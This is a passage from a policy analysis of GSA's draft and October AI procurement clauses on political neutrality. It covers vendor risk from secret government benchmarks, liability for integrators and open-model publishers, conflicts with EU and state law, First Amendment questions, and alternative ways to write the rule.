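Under GSA's June draft, the government could test a model with its own benchmarks and withhold the methods unless it took action against the vendor. Some secrecy is reasonable because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass the test. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, acknowledged this in its August comments.

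The association complained that vendors would not get even a general description of the tests. A vendor could work hard to make its model neutral and still lose the contract because an official interpreted the principles differently. This worry is realistic because slant scores depend heavily on the method, so the same model could pass the vendor's own test and fail the government's.

The risk grows if every agency has its own test. Suppose ten agencies each test an acceptable model that has a 5% chance of failing each test. If the results are independent, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real tests would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a vendor with many government customers would still face more risk than one with a single customer.

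The association predicts that companies will raise their prices to cover this risk, and that small firms without large legal departments will stay away. The October clause limits one part of the cost by capping what a vendor owes for removing its system at 25% of the order, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. If the vendor sees a 4% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is at most $100,000, or 1% of the price. Losing the rest of the order and its reputation with other agencies could easily cost the vendor more.

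Vendors would have had some protection even under the June draft. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) pointed out that the draft set no minimum time for repairs and suggested 30 or 60 days. That is plenty of time to rewrite a system prompt, but perhaps not to retrain a model and check that it still works.

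A false assurance of neutrality could have legal consequences too. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to liability connected with false claims. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. An honest disagreement about how to measure slant shouldn't count as a knowingly false claim, but a company may not want to risk paying for a legal defense.

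The October clause requires less, so vendors can comply with it more easily. But the government can still test for "other factors determined by the Government", as Will quotes the clause, and can suspend a model at any time. A vendor could apparently lose business over a test result even if it kept every promise in the contract.

As a compromise, an agency could publish the topics, the grading instructions and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as in a school exam. This is close to the association's own proposal for a general description of the benchmarks, which the government couldn't change after signing the contract.

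### Could better data count against a vendor?

The June draft listed training data selection as one way of embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that this would put virtually all models in violation, because every developer has to choose its data. That argument goes too far, because the draft prohibited choosing data in order to embed such judgments. A developer that deletes duplicates or spam is not doing that.

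Choices about whose writing to include are harder to classify. Suppose a developer adds text in African American English so that a benefits chatbot makes fewer mistakes with people who speak it. This improves accuracy, as the truth-seeking principle requires. But if the developer has also announced that it wants to "represent marginalised voices", an official could cite the announcement as evidence of an ideological purpose, even though the added text would be the same without it. A cautious developer would then say as little as possible about why it chose its data, which would make the model harder to assess.

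Nobody in the August comments reported that an agency had rejected a model for this reason. The prediction is still plausible because the order's description of DEI includes manipulating how a model represents race or sex.

Testing for demographic bias was safer under the draft, which required contractors to improve how they detect and mitigate bias. The Business Software Alliance saw a contradiction, because the neutrality principle seemed to prohibit filtering a model's outputs while this duty seemed to require it. A vendor could often comply with both. For example, correcting a model that rates job applicants as less intelligent because of their dialect doesn't favour a political party. The two requirements conflict when people disagree about what counts as unfair, as they do about a filter that blocks arguments against same-sex marriage.

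Careful testing could still have put a vendor at a disadvantage. The draft let the government ask for a model's "known biases". A company that tested its model on 20 groups and found three problems would have had three to report, while a company that ran no tests could truthfully have reported none. Disclosure rules work better when every vendor has to run the same tests. The Energy Department's testing requirements come closer to this.

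Under the October text, a vendor that broadens its training data no longer risks breaching this part of a GSA contract. The vendor still faces some risk because the executive order's own ban remains in force and agencies can ask about pretraining.

The duty to report changes that materially increase a model's "output bias" could also be hard to apply, because a single change can reduce one kind of bias while increasing another. For example, new dialect data might halve the error rate for people who speak that dialect but move the model slightly left on a political test. The vendor would have seven days to decide whether to report the change.

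### Who answers for a model's politics?

Many companies that sell AI to the government put another company's model into a product such as a document tool or a help desk. Members of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that they can't guarantee such a model's neutrality. They can't see its training data, and the big developers don't negotiate their standard terms or sign assurances for each government contract.

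Different parts of the industry disagreed about who should be exempt from responsibility. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports the positions of Palantir, which sells data platforms, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips and defended open models.

| Commenter | Whom it wanted to relieve of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Integrators, for faults in models they didn't build |
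| Business Software Alliance | Companies that build products on someone else's model |
| Palantir | Platforms that offer other companies' models |
| Nvidia | Publishers of open models who never receive government data |

Each request is reasonable alone, but if GSA had accepted all four, an agency using an open model through a platform might have had no company to hold responsible for the model's politics. The Business Software Alliance's answer was that the government should be responsible for the models it operates.

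The argument for holding the seller responsible is that it chose the model and can choose another. An agency can't negotiate with everyone who contributed to a product, so it relies on the company that signed the contract. If that company bears none of the risk, it has little reason to ask developers hard questions.

The coalition also understated how much an integrator controls. It told GSA that neutrality depends substantially on the underlying model, not on the integrator's system prompt or the documents the integrator connects to the model. But new system prompts alone shifted Grok's politics and made Claude treat the two sides more alike. An integrator can make a fairly neutral model partisan and sometimes make a slanted one more balanced.

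The coalition's proposed solution, which was better than its argument, was to hold a vendor liable only if the government could show that something the vendor did was linked to the fault. An agency could check this by running the same test with and without the vendor's system prompt and connected documents. If the slant appears only with the vendor's additions, the vendor should fix it. If it appears both times, the vendor may need to replace the model or ask its developer for help.

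PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the draft's obligations for developers of open models unworkable. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no idea that a contractor has used it in a product for the government. Nvidia and more than 230 other companies also argued in a letter that open models help users avoid depending on one provider. If the rules had driven open models out of government use, agencies would have lost models that outsiders can inspect and modify.

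Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the October clause mostly does this. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data, and can show compliance with written assurances from those subcontractors.

This is a sensible way to protect confidential records, because a company that never receives a record can't leak it. But it works poorly for political slant, which comes largely from the people who trained the model. If a model runs entirely on a contractor's servers, its developer may never receive government data, so the company with the most influence over the model's politics could have no duties under the clause.

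Congress has further complicated the division of responsibility. The Business Software Alliance cites a 2025 defence law that will limit which clauses the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products. GSA's contracts serve both military and civilian agencies, so the alliance feared that companies would need two sets of terms for the same model. The limit takes effect only when the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses, so this harm is also a prediction.

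### Rules from other governments

A company that sells one model in many places also has to satisfy laws with different aims. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to use sufficiently representative data and to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The EU has delayed these duties, so they can't yet have forced a vendor to choose between EU and US requirements.

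The conflict may never be severe. Checking whether a model works equally well for men and women is compatible with truth-seeking, and the AI Act's article doesn't require equal results for every group. Many products will also fall under only one of the two sets of rules, because the article covers high-risk systems while the American rules cover all language models.

Some state laws come closer to conflicting with the federal order. In Illinois, an amendment that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whatever the employer intended. The federal order treats unconscious bias as an ideological concept, so a vendor that changes a hiring tool for Illinois employers might worry that a federal buyer will see the change as ideological. But if the tool was penalising people for something unrelated to the job, the change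 also makes it more accurate. The two laws would conflict only if equal treatment under state law required the tool to make less accurate predictions, as in the earlier example of the bank and its two groups of borrowers.

OMB allows but does not require agencies to ask about changes made to a model for other governments. GSA's June draft required contractors to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the model to follow foreign rules. The Business Software Alliance called this unworkable because its members design one product for many markets, and a feature such as human oversight may satisfy European law, American law and a customer's request at once.

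Agencies still have a good reason to ask. One that uses a model to summarise foreign news would want to know if a government had requested a preference like the one Qwen 2.5 showed for China. The alliance's fallback proposal would cover this case. It would limit disclosure to changes that a foreign government requested and that make the model materially different from the standard version. But it would not cover a developer that follows a censorship law without a specific request, or one that builds censorship into the standard version for all its customers.

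### The government as a buyer of speech

The First Amendment gives the government more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a family planning programme it funded. Supporters of the neutrality rules can argue that an agency's chatbot is an easier case because it speaks for the agency. On this view, an agency that can tell its press officers to stay neutral should also be able to buy a neutral chatbot.

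Opponents can point to the Court's decision in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). The government had required groups that received HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court also held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking about public affairs.

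Much therefore depends on whether a vendor can comply by changing only the version it sells to the government. If a different system prompt is enough, the rule looks more like the one in the family planning case. If the vendor has to retrain the model it sells to everyone, the rule affects speech that the government isn't paying for. The order concerns how developers build their models, so it is more open to challenge on this point than a rule about an agency's own chatbot would be.

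It is also unsettled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. The principles a developer writes to guide its model are easier to defend as the developer's speech than any particular answer, which the developer never saw.

Courts are especially wary of rules that single out a viewpoint. In April, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), four civil liberties and democracy groups, told GSA that no company could comply with its March draft because the draft required unbiased AI while naming certain views as disfavoured. GSA has since removed the reference to DEI, but the order still contains it.

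### Effects on the chatbots the public uses

Training a large model is expensive, so companies would rather not train a separate one for the government. If federal buyers demand changes to training, those changes may affect everyone who uses the same model. Supporters could welcome this as a correction that the market failed to make. Critics could object that the administration would be shaping private users' conversations with the model without Congress passing a law about them.

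Companies may also change their models without being asked. City Journal predicted that AI labs might "instinctively self-correct" to please the new administration, but left open whether the changes would be meaningful or cosmetic. It suggested that Meta had already done something similar when it suspended fact-checking on its social networks.

There is little evidence so far that procurement rules have changed the politics of public chatbots. Grok was the only chatbot that had moved noticeably in Brookings' tests, and Elon Musk had his own reasons for changing it. Meta's work on Llama 4's left lean and Anthropic's first political assessments came before the order, so the order can't be the only reason for such efforts.

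An agency that pays for a careful comparison of several models could publish it, a useful side effect that could benefit schools, newspapers and ordinary users. At present, they mostly can't benefit from agencies' testing. Hickok complains that the public doesn't know which models many agencies use or what risks the agencies found.

Changing a model for federal buyers could also make it less useful, depending on the method. In joint comments filed in August, EPIC and three other groups warned that undefined neutrality standards could harm accuracy, reliability and safety (EPIC, 2026). In experiments by Phan and colleagues, a neutral prompt made Claude less helpful, while retraining made a small model more helpful. Neither result measures factual accuracy, the most serious of EPIC's concerns, so that part of the warning remains untested.

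### When the meaning of "neutral" changes

A future president could replace the order's examples of ideology with climate scepticism or Christian nationalism and keep the rest of the text. The same model could then pass one year and fail the next, and conservatives who support the current rules might regret having created them.

The Association for Competitive Technology warned that test methods could change with a new administration or agency head. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told Will that the October clause has much less potential for political misuse than the earlier drafts did, but he thinks it still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

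Officials can use purchasing power against a company without a neutrality rule. CDT and its partners report that nearly a dozen agencies quickly stopped using Claude during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. So far there is less evidence of officials using a neutrality test against a company.

Lenient enforcement can also be political. Hickok's main example is Grok, which the administration kept using after it spread claims of "white genocide" and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Grok remained available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that more than three million people can use. A White House official had told the Senate that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of them in this case.

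The example is troubling but doesn't prove favouritism. Hickok's evidence comes from the public chatbot, and when *The New York Times* tested Grok's business version, it answered political questions much more neutrally. The contract with xAI also predates OMB's guidance, and some military uses of Grok may be exempt from the guidance. If the government published test results for the version it uses, people could judge the decision.

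### Other ways to write the rule

The lightest alternative is to require only disclosure. The Business Software Alliance preferred this for the models inside a product, and City Journal wrote that a law requiring companies to disclose their training methods, data sources and known biases could win support from both parties. A disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to define neutrality, and leaves a new administration less to reinterpret.

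The weakness of relying on disclosure is that companies can disclose very little. Hickok notes that the published description of Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias", and that OMB doesn't ask vendors to name their sources of data. Users' complaints often go only to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. A better rule would require companies to publish specified test results, along with the prompts and grading instructions. Hickok and City Journal both call for independent evaluators, because vendors have an interest in good scores.

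Agencies could instead test each model on the job they are buying it for. An agency buying a benefits chatbot could take 500 real questions and write versions of each that differ only in the user's party or dialect. The chatbot should give the same facts about eligibility in every version. This kind of test avoids most arguments about where the political centre is, and it would also catch demographic bias. It is less useful for a general assistant that may get questions about anything, and preparing a separate test for every purchase takes staff and money.

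The Business Software Alliance wanted agencies to use established public benchmarks, which would be cheaper and would let vendors check their models in advance. But Hickok warns that companies can tune their models to popular tests and still have problems in real use. An agency could reasonably use a public benchmark as a first check, then test the model on a smaller set of questions from its own work that the vendor hasn't seen.

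Letting users choose a political perspective would suit some government work. A policy analyst might want the best conservative case against a regulation and the best liberal case for it, and the order already allows such requests. But it would be a bad way to run a public help desk, because a taxpayer's deductions don't depend on politics and most people wouldn't expect a tax office to ask about their political preferences.

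An agency could also buy from several vendors. Employees could compare answers, and the agency could switch if one model became unreliable or one company fell out with the government. GSA could make this easier by adopting the coalition's proposal to negotiate terms directly with leading developers and publish a list of approved models. But using several models won't correct a slant they share, and most of them lean left on American issues. Someone who contacts an agency's only chatbot will also get one model's answer, even if the agency has contracts for several.
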